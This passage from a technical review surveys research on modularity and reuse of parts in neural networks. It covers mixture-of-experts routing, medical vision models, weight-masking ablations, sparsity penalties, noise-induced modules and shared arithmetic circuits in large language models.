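The local term favours a clear choice of expert for each token, and the global term favours different choices for different tokens. Suppose there are two caption tokens and two experts. If both tokens go to expert 1 with certainty, both terms are 0. If each token goes to a different expert with certainty, the local term is still 0 but the global term falls to −0.69, so training pushes towards the second arrangement. The global term has no further effect once text uses a chosen minimum number of experts. Routing also became more stable when the experts processed the tokens with the most decisive scores first, so that any skipped tokens had less decisive scores.

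With these changes, some experts processed one kind of data and others processed both. Some of the experts that handled images received mostly colours and lines, and others faces or writing. The division was far from complete, since most experts in two smaller models, with eight experts per layer, handled both images and text from the training data.

Mustafa and colleagues also tested versions in which they set more of the division by hand. The table shows how often each version correctly named the object in a photograph, given either no labelled examples or ten per category.

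| Version | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided network | 49.8% | 43.8% |
| Two undivided networks, one for images and one for text | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Experts with one shared router | 56.9% | 50.5% |
| Experts with one router for each kind of data | 56.8% | 50.5% |
| 27 experts reserved for images and 5 for text | 56.8% | 50.1% |

The three versions with experts performed about equally well, so it hardly mattered whether the network learned which experts handled which data or the designers decided it. All three have far more parameters than the undivided network, which probably explains much of their lead. The version with reserved experts trained more stably and needed no entropy terms. Mustafa and colleagues still preferred the shared router because reserving experts by hand would become awkward with dozens of kinds of data.

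Removing experts shows the overlap more clearly. One version could process captions with only 4 of its 32 experts per layer and lose little accuracy. Accuracy on images fell more as experts were removed, even though the researchers started with those that handled the fewest image tokens, so images used nearly all of the experts.

### Assigning weights by rule

Liang, Yu and colleagues dropped the learned router. In their Mixture-of-Transformers, text, images and speech each have their own feed-forward blocks and attention matrices, so a token's data type determines which weights it uses. All tokens share only the attention step, where each token can draw on every other. The researchers chose this design partly because the activity of an ordinary model trained on all three data types fell into a separate cluster for each. This is weaker support for the design than it seems, because such clusters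 can still share directions for meaning, as the two-neuron example of cats and dogs showed.

The results are stronger evidence. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on text and images matched an ordinary model of the same size using 55.8% of the training computation, with the largest gain on images. In a second set-up, the model learned to generate images by gradually removing noise. It matched the ordinary model's image results with about a third of the computation, but its text results hardly improved.

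The rule also beat a learned router. A mixture with four experts did worse than Mixture-of-Transformers throughout, especially on images and speech. With two kinds of data, extra weights cannot explain this, because the four experts add $9D^2$ weights to a layer and Mixture-of-Transformers adds only $7D^2$. With speech included, Mixture-of-Transformers adds $14D^2$, so extra weights might account for some of its lead. Liang, Yu and colleagues suspect that learned routing is unstable early in training, when neither the router nor the experts have learned much.

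To see which kinds of data interfere, they trained versions in which two of the three shared one set of weights.

| Sharing one set of weights | Effect compared with full separation |
|---|---|
| Text and images | Both lost their gains |
| Text and speech | Both got worse |
| Images and speech | Speech got worse, images kept most of their gains |

Interference between images and speech was mostly one-way. No pair of data types did better together than apart, which goes against the idea that training on one kind of data helps another. But this result concerns weights at a given amount of computation. Tokens of all kinds still exchanged information through attention, and Tong and colleagues found some transfer between text and images in models with separate feed-forward blocks.

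The rule also doesn't specify how to divide the work within one kind of data. When Liang, Yu and colleagues gave the text part four experts and a learned router, performance on text improved further and performance on images did not get worse. Their best design therefore fixed the division between kinds of data by hand and let the network learn the division within text.

### Medical images and a shared reference

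Medical images are a harder case because an X-ray, an ultrasound scan and a photograph of a tissue slide are produced by quite different physical processes but may show the same disease. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes the usual approach, which keeps knowledge about each kind of image in separate experts on top of a shared network. The risk is that each expert learns on its own and nothing learned from one kind of image reaches the others.

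In *Learning Emergent Modular Representations in Multi-modality Medical Vision Foundation Models*, He, You and Li (2026) tried to get both separation and sharing. Their model, DEX, has twelve layers, each with eight experts and an extra block called the director. The router scores the experts once for the whole image instead of once per token, because a small patch of an X-ray can look much like a patch of something else.

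The director has the same structure as an expert but learns differently. After each training step, its weights $\eta$ move slightly towards the average of the experts' weights $\theta_r$, where each expert counts in proportion to its use $\Omega_r$ in that step:

$$\eta \leftarrow m\,\eta + (1-m)\sum_r \Omega_r\,\theta_r$$

The number $m$ starts at 0.99 and rises to 1, so the director changes slowly and ends up as a running summary of all the experts. A second training term rewards the active experts for producing output that points in the same direction as the director's. This pull is twelve times stronger in the last layer than in the first, so the early layers can treat an X-ray and a tissue slide differently, while the later layers are pushed toward a shared representation.

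He, You and Li trained DEX on nearly five million medical images of ten kinds, then adapted it to 26 medical tasks. DEX averaged 78.4, on a scale where 100 is perfect. An undivided network trained on the same images averaged 73.1, and DEX scored higher on all ten kinds. A network of the same undivided design, trained on 1.28 million ordinary photographs, averaged 73.3, so training on nearly four times as many medical images did not improve the average. One would expect this if the different kinds of image interfered with each other.

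They also added the parts one at a time and tested two of the tasks.

| Version | Pneumonia on X-rays | Cell nuclei on tissue slides |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 83.6 | 72.2 |
| Undivided network trained on the medical images | 86.1 | 78.4 |
| With experts | 88.4 | 78.5 |
| With experts and director | 90.7 | 81.1 |

On the tissue slides, the experts brought almost no gain until the director was added. The evidence covers only two tasks, but it agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that separate parts need not divide the work usefully.

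The experts in DEX overlap to varying degrees in the types of image they handle. The network relied on a few experts each for CT and MRI scans, but used many for ordinary photographs and endoscope images. Some experts were active for several types, such as ultrasound and X-ray. These figures measure only how often an expert is active, so they don't establish whether any single expert is a module.

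Separating the kinds of image is not a problem in itself. *M-IDoL*, another medical model, deliberately learns distinct representations for five kinds of image and outperforms earlier models on a range of clinical tasks. The undivided network's problem was more likely that learning to tell the kinds apart interfered with learning finer distinctions within each.

### Experts modelled on brain networks

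These models are divided by the kind of data. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) instead divided language models by the kind of thinking. They split each layer of small pretrained models, including Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, into four experts. The language, logic and social experts correspond respectively to the brain's language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks. The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people daydream, remember or imagine the future.

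The experts would not take on these roles by themselves, so AlKhamissi and colleagues trained the model in three stages. They first trained only the experts, on a small set of examples chosen to give each expert a start in its own domain. They then trained only the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on a large general collection of instructions.

The experts kept their roles after the last stage of training. The router sent arithmetic mostly to the logic expert and questions about people to the social expert, and the language expert was active in the early layers whatever the subject. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two sets of maths problems, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. In two broader collections, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several. The standard brain-imaging comparisons also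 identified units in the expected experts.

That is a clearer division than AlKhamissi and colleagues found for maths in most ordinary models. Han and colleagues found similar domains that formed on their own, but in much larger models. Building the domains in may matter most for models too small to develop them. A fair test would compare models with and without built-in domains at the same size and with the same ablation.

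The divided models matched or beat comparable models on the reasoning tests, so dividing them did not reduce accuracy. For the broad collections, the researchers also reported the best score obtained after removing at most one expert. Removing none was one of the options, so this score can only stay the same or go up, and part of the reported gain may come from luck in picking the best of five options.

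The more distinctive benefit is that someone running the model can switch off an expert or send tokens to a chosen one, for example to favour a social reading of a question over a logical one. EPFL, the Swiss institute where researchers built the model, presents this as a way for users to influence how it approaches a question. An ordinary model has no part with a known role to switch off unless researchers first identify one.

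### When modules should need less data

The case for separate parts so far rests on particular models, but *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general argument about how much data a network needs.

Suppose the input varies along $m$ independent dimensions. Ten values along one dimension need 10 examples, but ten values along each of six dimensions give a million combinations. Boopathy and colleagues capture this in a simplified model of learning, in which a network with $p$ adjustable weights cannot represent a fraction

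$$(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}}$$

of the variation in the function it has to learn, where $\Omega$ is a constant above 1. Take $\Omega = 2$ and $p = 1{,}023$. The network misses about 3% of the variation if the input has one dimension, 80% if it has five and 99% if it has ten. More weights would help, but fixing more weights takes more examples.

Now suppose the task is really a sum of separate functions, each of which depends on only $b$ directions of the input, and give the network one module for each function:

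$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\hat{y}_j\big(\hat{U}_j^{\top}x\big)$$

Here $\hat{U}_j$ picks out the directions that module $j$ receives. The exponent in the missing fraction now contains $b$ instead of $m$. If each module receives one direction, the fraction stays at 3% whether the whole input has five dimensions or ten. The network also has to find the right directions, which gets harder as $m$ grows, but in the simplified model this difficulty disappears once there are enough examples to determine all the weights.

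The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is not true of real networks, though similar approximations often predict their errors well. It also assumes that the task is a sum of parts and that the modules divide it into those same parts. The last assumption is hard to meet in practice. Boopathy and colleagues report that *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) found that networks with built-in modules often fail to make the best use of them, even when the modules could in principle solve the task efficiently.

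Boopathy and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained networks to predict sums of sine waves, each of which depended on one direction of the input. A modular network with random starting weights did worse than an undivided one, although the task had exactly the structure assumed in the theory.

They then changed how the modules are initialized. Before ordinary training, their procedure searches for directions $\hat{U}_j$ that let the modules fit the training data with small weights. They reasoned that wrong directions would need large weights. With this initialization, the modular network needed fewer examples than either of the others, and its directions closely matched the true ones. It did nearly as well as a network that was given the true directions.

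The procedure also worked on images. Each input consisted of several small photographs joined together, and the network had to classify all of them at once. After the search, but before any training on the task, each module responded to a single photograph. The trained network could classify combinations of objects that had never occurred together in training. Contrary to the theory, the number of examples it needed still grew with the size of the input, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training.

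So the theoretical advantage depends on modules that match the parts of the task, and ordinary training often does not produce that match. Béna and Goodman, who also cite Mittal and colleagues on this point, add that even when the parts of a network specialise, the network does not always combine them to solve new problems.

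## Whether learned parts are reused in arithmetic networks

A network can have parts specialised for its task without reusing them. For example, computing both a × b and (c + d) × e takes two multiplications. The network could send both pairs of numbers through one multiplier, or it could learn two multipliers that have no weights in common.

A network that reused one multiplier for both products would train it on examples of both. If c + d covers a wider range of numbers than a, training on the second product would also help the network handle larger values of a.

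### Masks over frozen weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested for both properties by finding the weights that each function needs. They looked at weights because a unit can do little more than pass signals along, so two functions can share a unit and still use different weights for the computation.

They first train a network on everything and freeze its weights $w$. Every weight then gets an adjustable number $l_i$, which sets the probability that the weight stays in the network. Training adjusts only these numbers, using examples of a single function, to minimise

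$$E(w \odot b) + \alpha \sum_i l_i, \qquad b_i = 1 \ \text{with probability}\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}},\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

$E$ is the error on the chosen function, and $w \odot b$ leaves each weight unchanged or sets it to zero. The second term pushes every $l_i$ down, so a weight is kept only if removing it would raise the error. At the end, the program keeps the weights whose probability of being kept is above one half. The mask is binary because one that could also rescale weights might change what the network computes.

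The experimenters can then keep only the selected weights, to test whether they are enough to perform the function, or remove only those weights, which is an ordinary ablation.

A mask with millions of switches might still build a new function from weights that used to do something else. Csordás and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, pairs of masks trained for the same task in the same image network had an average Jaccard overlap of 93%. Second, accuracy fell little in almost every network when they masked only the layers near the input or only those near the output, so the masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones.

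### The same addition learned twice

In the first experiment, a network added or multiplied two-digit numbers and gave the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and a label indicated which one to perform. The table shows how often a feed-forward network, one without feedback connections, was right.

| Weights left in the network | Addition correct | Multiplication correct |
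|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those selected for addition | 100% | 0% |
| Only those selected for multiplication | 1% | 100% |
| All except those selected for addition | 13% | 69% |
| All except those selected for multiplication | 20% | 17% |

With only the addition weights, the network added even when the label asked for a product. So each operation has a set of weights that can perform it but not the other. But the ablations in the last two rows show only a single dissociation, because removing the multiplication weights ruined both operations. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two sets overlapped most near the inputs and outputs. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing either set ruined both operations.

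Their second experiment tested reuse. The network received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. The operation and the range of numbers were identical, and the feed-forward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same hidden weights for both sums, but it mostly used different ones. Removing the weights for a + b cut accuracy on that sum to 20% and left c + d at 94%, while removing the weights for c + d cut accuracy on that sum to 21% and left a + b at 92%. The LSTM separated the two sums almost perfectly.

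This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function. The ablation test can show that two abilities depend on different parts, but not that the parts do different things.

Separate input and output units guarantee that some weights differ between the two sums, so Csordás and colleagues repeated the ablation on the hidden layers alone. In the feed-forward network, accuracy fell to 7% or 8% on the sum whose weights they removed and to about 62% on the other, a weaker separation. In the LSTM, the figures were 16% and at least 97%. When they removed one sum's hidden weights but left the input and output layers completely intact, the feed-forward and recurrent networks still got about 90% of both sums right. Csordás and colleagues don't know why, but the networks seem to contain several spare ways of adding.

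They also trained one network on a series of tasks that each scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits differently. A new first layer could undo the scrambling, so every later layer could in principle serve all the tasks. They froze the weights each task had used, and a learned mask selected weights for the next task from both the frozen and the unused ones. Fewer than 20% of the weights were shared while there was free space, and sharing rose only when the network filled up. Initialising the masks to strongly favour old weights produced much more sharing in the later layers. So the network could reuse its parts, but training did not favour reuse.

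### Why routing is hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in moving data to a shared part and back. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring c and d to the adder in the same form as a and b, then send the answer to a different set of outputs. In an ordinary network the same weights both move and transform data, and nothing in training encourages the two sets of inputs to arrive in the same form.

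One of their control experiments fits this explanation. After training, they copied the input and output weights of one sum over those of the other, so both pairs reached the hidden layers in the same form. The masks then showed almost perfect sharing in the hidden layers. The experiment was meant to check that the method can detect sharing, but it also shows that one adder is enough once the routing is done for the network.

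The explanation would also explain why the recurrent networks reused one memory mechanism in many tasks. All the tasks had the same input and output units, so the networks had little routing to learn. Similarly, in the arithmetic networks, two different operations with common inputs and outputs shared more weights than two identical operations with separate inputs and outputs.

### Commands, harder problems and image classes

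If a network has general parts, it should need no extra weights for new combinations of familiar elements. Csordás and colleagues tested this with SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". Networks trained on only some of the combinations usually fail on the rest, possibly because they have learned the right rule but have too little evidence that it applies to "jump". To rule this out, the researchers trained the network on all kinds of combinations, then trained a mask to keep only the weights needed for a restricted set in which, for example, "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked network did much worse on the combinations missing from that set, so the full network had been using weights specific to them. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP".

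Some of the learning was still general, since the masked networks did clearly better on the missing combinations than networks trained only on the restricted set. Transformers behaved like the LSTM. Training masks on the easy problems in a school mathematics set lowered accuracy on the hard ones, although the same rules govern both.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, object that Csordás and colleagues never looked for the parts that a rule-based solution would contain, such as a general "repeat" operation. Lepori and colleagues looked for such parts in other tasks. In one, a network had to find the odd one out among four pictures of two shapes. In the other three pictures, one shape was inside the other and touching it. They trained one mask to find the weights for "inside" and another to find those for "touching". In many networks, removing the "inside" weights hurt performance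 more on cases that depended on "inside" than on cases that depended on "touching", and removing the "touching" weights had the opposite effect. Tests on grammatical agreement in a small language model gave similar results, more reliably if the model had been pretrained on ordinary text.

A few of their results were no better than those from masks on networks with random weights, and they had to name the parts in advance. The main limitation for studying reuse is that each network learned only one rule, so the experiments show that a network can break a rule into parts but not that it uses the same part in a second rule.

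Csordás and colleagues also studied networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They trained a mask on nine classes and tested it on all ten. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in a much deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the networks misclassified them as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. The drop probably overstates how specialised the weights are, because a mask trained without aeroplanes gains accuracy by removing any weights that make the network answer "aeroplane".

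### A penalty on connections

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, changed the training instead of the wiring. Their main network receives two 7-bit numbers, a and b, and computes five results at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each result has its own seven output units, which give its last seven bits. The network is fully connected, with three hidden layers of 300 units each. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the weights.

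To see which weights matter for which rule, Shi and colleagues measured how much each rule's output changed when they removed one weight, or estimated this from gradients. For each rule they then selected the top quarter of the weights in each layer, leaving out any with practically no effect. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, the weight's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}$$

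A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally for all five scores 0, and one split evenly between two rules scores 0.375. A layer's modularity, $M$, is the average of its weights' scores, with important weights counting for more.

Without a penalty, the median $M$ for the weights leading into the third hidden layer was 0.277 at the end of training. It was 0.883 with a penalty of strength 5 and 0.874 with strength 10. The weights into the first layer stayed much less specialised, as one would expect from the design, since all five rules share their inputs but each has its own outputs. As in Csordás's networks, whether weights are shared depends on whether the inputs and outputs are shared.

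The absolute values of $M$ need careful interpretation because the score depends on how many weights each rule selects. If each rule selected a random quarter of the weights, all equally important, $M$ would be about 0.51, and with a random 5% it would be about 0.88. The penalty greatly reduces the number of weights that matter, so part of the rise in $M$ could come from each rule selecting fewer weights. A comparison with random selections from the surviving weights would show how much.

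The better evidence comes from tests in which Shi and colleagues keep only one rule's weights. These small subnetworks preserved most of the accuracy on their own rule and lost accuracy on the others. The same was true for logical rules, for arithmetic on pictures of digits and in a small transformer. The size of the loss is hard to judge because the tests count correct bits rather than correct answers, and some bits are easy to guess (the second-lowest bit of a square is always 0).

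### Why L1 and not L2

The effective penalty, known as L1, adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. L2, the more common one, adds up their squares. The difference lies in what happens to small weights. Suppose the error on its own would be lowest with a weight at $c$ and rises as $\tfrac12(w-c)^2$. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best weights are

$$\text{L1: } w = \max(c - 0.1,\ 0) \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } w = \frac{c}{1.2}$$

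for positive $c$. A useful weight with $c = 1$ ends at 0.9 under L1 and 0.83 under L2. A marginal one with $c = 0.05$ ends at exactly 0 under L1 and at 0.042 under L2. L1 pushes on a weight equally hard however small it gets, while the push from L2 fades as the weight approaches zero. So if a unit helps one rule a lot and four others a little, L1 deletes the four weak connections and L2 keeps them all.

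L2 also favors spreading a job across several weights. The L1 penalty is the same for one weight of 1 as for two weights of 0.5, but the L2 penalty for the two smaller weights is half as large. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the L2 networks had larger subnetworks, lower accuracy on each subnetwork's own rule and lower $M$ in the deeper layers. Their proof that L1 can recover the right set of weights covers only a linear model, which they treat as a rough local description of the real network.

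### Recombining parts without retraining

Shi and colleagues then tested whether they could reuse the extracted parts. They built a(a + b) in two ways from subnetworks taken from one trained network:

- The addition part computed a + b. They rounded its outputs to 0 or 1 and fed them, together with a, into the multiplication part.
- The square part computed a² and the multiplication part computed ab. They rounded both results and fed them into the addition part.

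Neither construction involved retraining any weights. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both were at least as accurate on a(a + b) as the full network, which had been trained directly on that rule. Recombination also worked without the penalty, but the parts were much larger.

The rounding helps a great deal here because it returns each intermediate result to the format in which the network receives its inputs. Every rule keeps only the last seven bits, so a + b always lies in the range the multiplication part already handles. The standard was also modest. In the weakest of the 120 networks, 78% of the bits for a(a + b) were right, which would mean only about 18% of answers were fully correct if the errors were independent.

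More importantly, the researchers did the routing themselves. They chose the order of the parts, picked the right output units and ran the parts one after another. Csordás and colleagues think ordinary networks fail to learn this routing. The experiment therefore shows only that the parts can be reused. The network may not use its addition part at all when it computes a(a + b) in a single pass.

### Noise as a cause of modules

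Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found a different way for modules to form, and their results partly conflict with Shi's. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on four unrelated curves, each with its own input and output. The ideal wiring is four separate channels, but the channels mixed when the network was trained without noise or with noise of a constant size. Four separate channels formed when the noise in each unit grew with the unit's activity, as it does in real neurons.

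They showed mathematically that constant noise acts like an L2 penalty, and L2 does not change if the activity is rotated, so mixing two channels costs nothing. Noise that grows with activity acts approximately like a penalty on

$$\sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, h_j^2$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ and $W_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $i$ in the next layer. Adding this penalty to training without any noise also produced four channels. A plain penalty on activity did too, but it left some units permanently silent. The new penalty avoids this because a unit with tiny outgoing weights pays almost nothing and can become active again.

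The activation function mattered here too. The channels were much clearer with a version of ReLU than with tanh, and they did not form in a linear network.

L1 was not enough in these experiments, and in a simple linear network it produced sparse wiring without channels. Qian and colleagues searched for clusters in the wiring, while Shi and colleagues measured each weight's effect on the answers. These are different tests, because a network can have separate functions without clustered wiring. But both groups found that L2 alone does not produce modules, so the L2-type penalty common in language models is a less likely cause of any specialised neurons in them.

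Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed for modules to emerge this way grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs. Boopathy and colleagues argue that the same is true of undivided networks. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples that are close together in every direction.

### A held-out region

Qian and colleagues also tested whether modules help with new combinations, but with a network whose modules they built in. It had to learn a bell-shaped function of two numbers:

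$$f(x_1, x_2) = e^{-2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)}$$

Three networks were trained on pairs of numbers with the same sign and tested on pairs with opposite signs. The modular network processed each number in its own block before combining them. The second was fully connected, and the third had the same narrow middle as the modular network but mixed the numbers from the start.

The modular network was nearly as accurate on the held-out region as on the training region, while the other two networks were much less accurate there. Each block had been trained on both positive and negative values of its own number, so only the combinations in the held-out region were new. The blocks had learned to square their inputs, up to a constant factor and shift. The modular network had the same advantage on randomly generated functions with randomly chosen held-out patches.

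Even with the right wiring, the modular network learned a wrong solution in about 2 or 3 of 20 runs, one that fits the training data just as well as the right one. In its simplest form, each block outputs the square of a positive number and *minus* the square of a negative one, and the last part ignores the sign of the sum. This gives the correct result when the inputs have the same sign. For 0.5 and −0.5, the two outputs cancel and the network outputs 1 instead of 0.37.

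None of these studies showed that modules that emerged in training improve performance on a held-out region. A large benefit may also be hard to show, because a network needs dense data to discover its modules, which leaves few regions to hold out.

### Reuse in large language models

Large language models reuse learned parts in at least some cases. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could find the answer by moving around it. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, take part in the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

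The researchers tested for reuse by copying activity between tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activity from a question about August into a plain sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. They had fitted the copying directions separately for each task, so success across tasks is good evidence that the tasks share a representation of the sum.

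The reused part did not always lead to a correct answer. The model often fails on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?", but in 63% of its wrong answers, the copied activity contained the correct sum (30 in this example). In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found another reused part in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Three attention heads track how much is left before a target length, whether the model is writing a ten-word sentence or predicting where a string of random characters will end. When the researchers replaced the activity at the ends of earlier strings with activity from shorter ones, the model predicted that the next string would be shorter too. The evidence that the heads serve many other tasks, such as formatting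 tables, is weaker because it comes mostly from looking for texts that activate them.

How much reuse researchers find depends on the size of the parts they count. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently the same parts of Gemma-2-2B matter across different examples of one task. Consistency was 91% to 100% for whole components, but for addition it was 41% for learned features and 4% for single neurons. Different sums may need different neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models use separate groups of neurons for each digit of the result, and Llama's 28 addition neurons also divide into groups that respond to different patterns in the sum.

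The small networks are a poor guide to how often large models reuse parts, partly because they are less short of space. Csordás's feed-forward network had at least 12 million weights for sums with only 10,000 possible pairs of numbers each, so it could easily fit a second adder. A language model has to fit far more skills into its weights, and in the scrambled-digit experiment sharing rose when space ran out.

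The other reason is that a language model's tasks already share their inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues doubted that attention would solve the routing problem, but said it might help if all the functions had the same inputs and outputs and if each step performed one function. Llama comes close to this. By layer 18, attention has moved both numbers to the last token of the question, whether they came from months or digits, and one block can add them.

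The small networks do show that training can leave two copies of a function side by side, and that neither good performance nor a clean ablation would reveal the duplication. Csordás and colleagues also describe a limit that should hold for networks of any size. A transformer can use the same part for a × b and c × d at once, but not for both steps of a × b × c in one pass, because the second step needs the result of the first and the layers run only once. It would need another multiplier in a later layer. A language model can get around this by writing down the intermediate result, which then passes through the same layers as new input. Shi and colleagues did much the same by hand when they rounded the output of one part and fed it to the next.

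Whether reuse improves generalisation in large models is a newer question. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses an independently located circuit to predict which individual problems a model will get right when the format changes. This is a more direct test than any of the small-network experiments, because it links the sharing of a part to success on particular problems.
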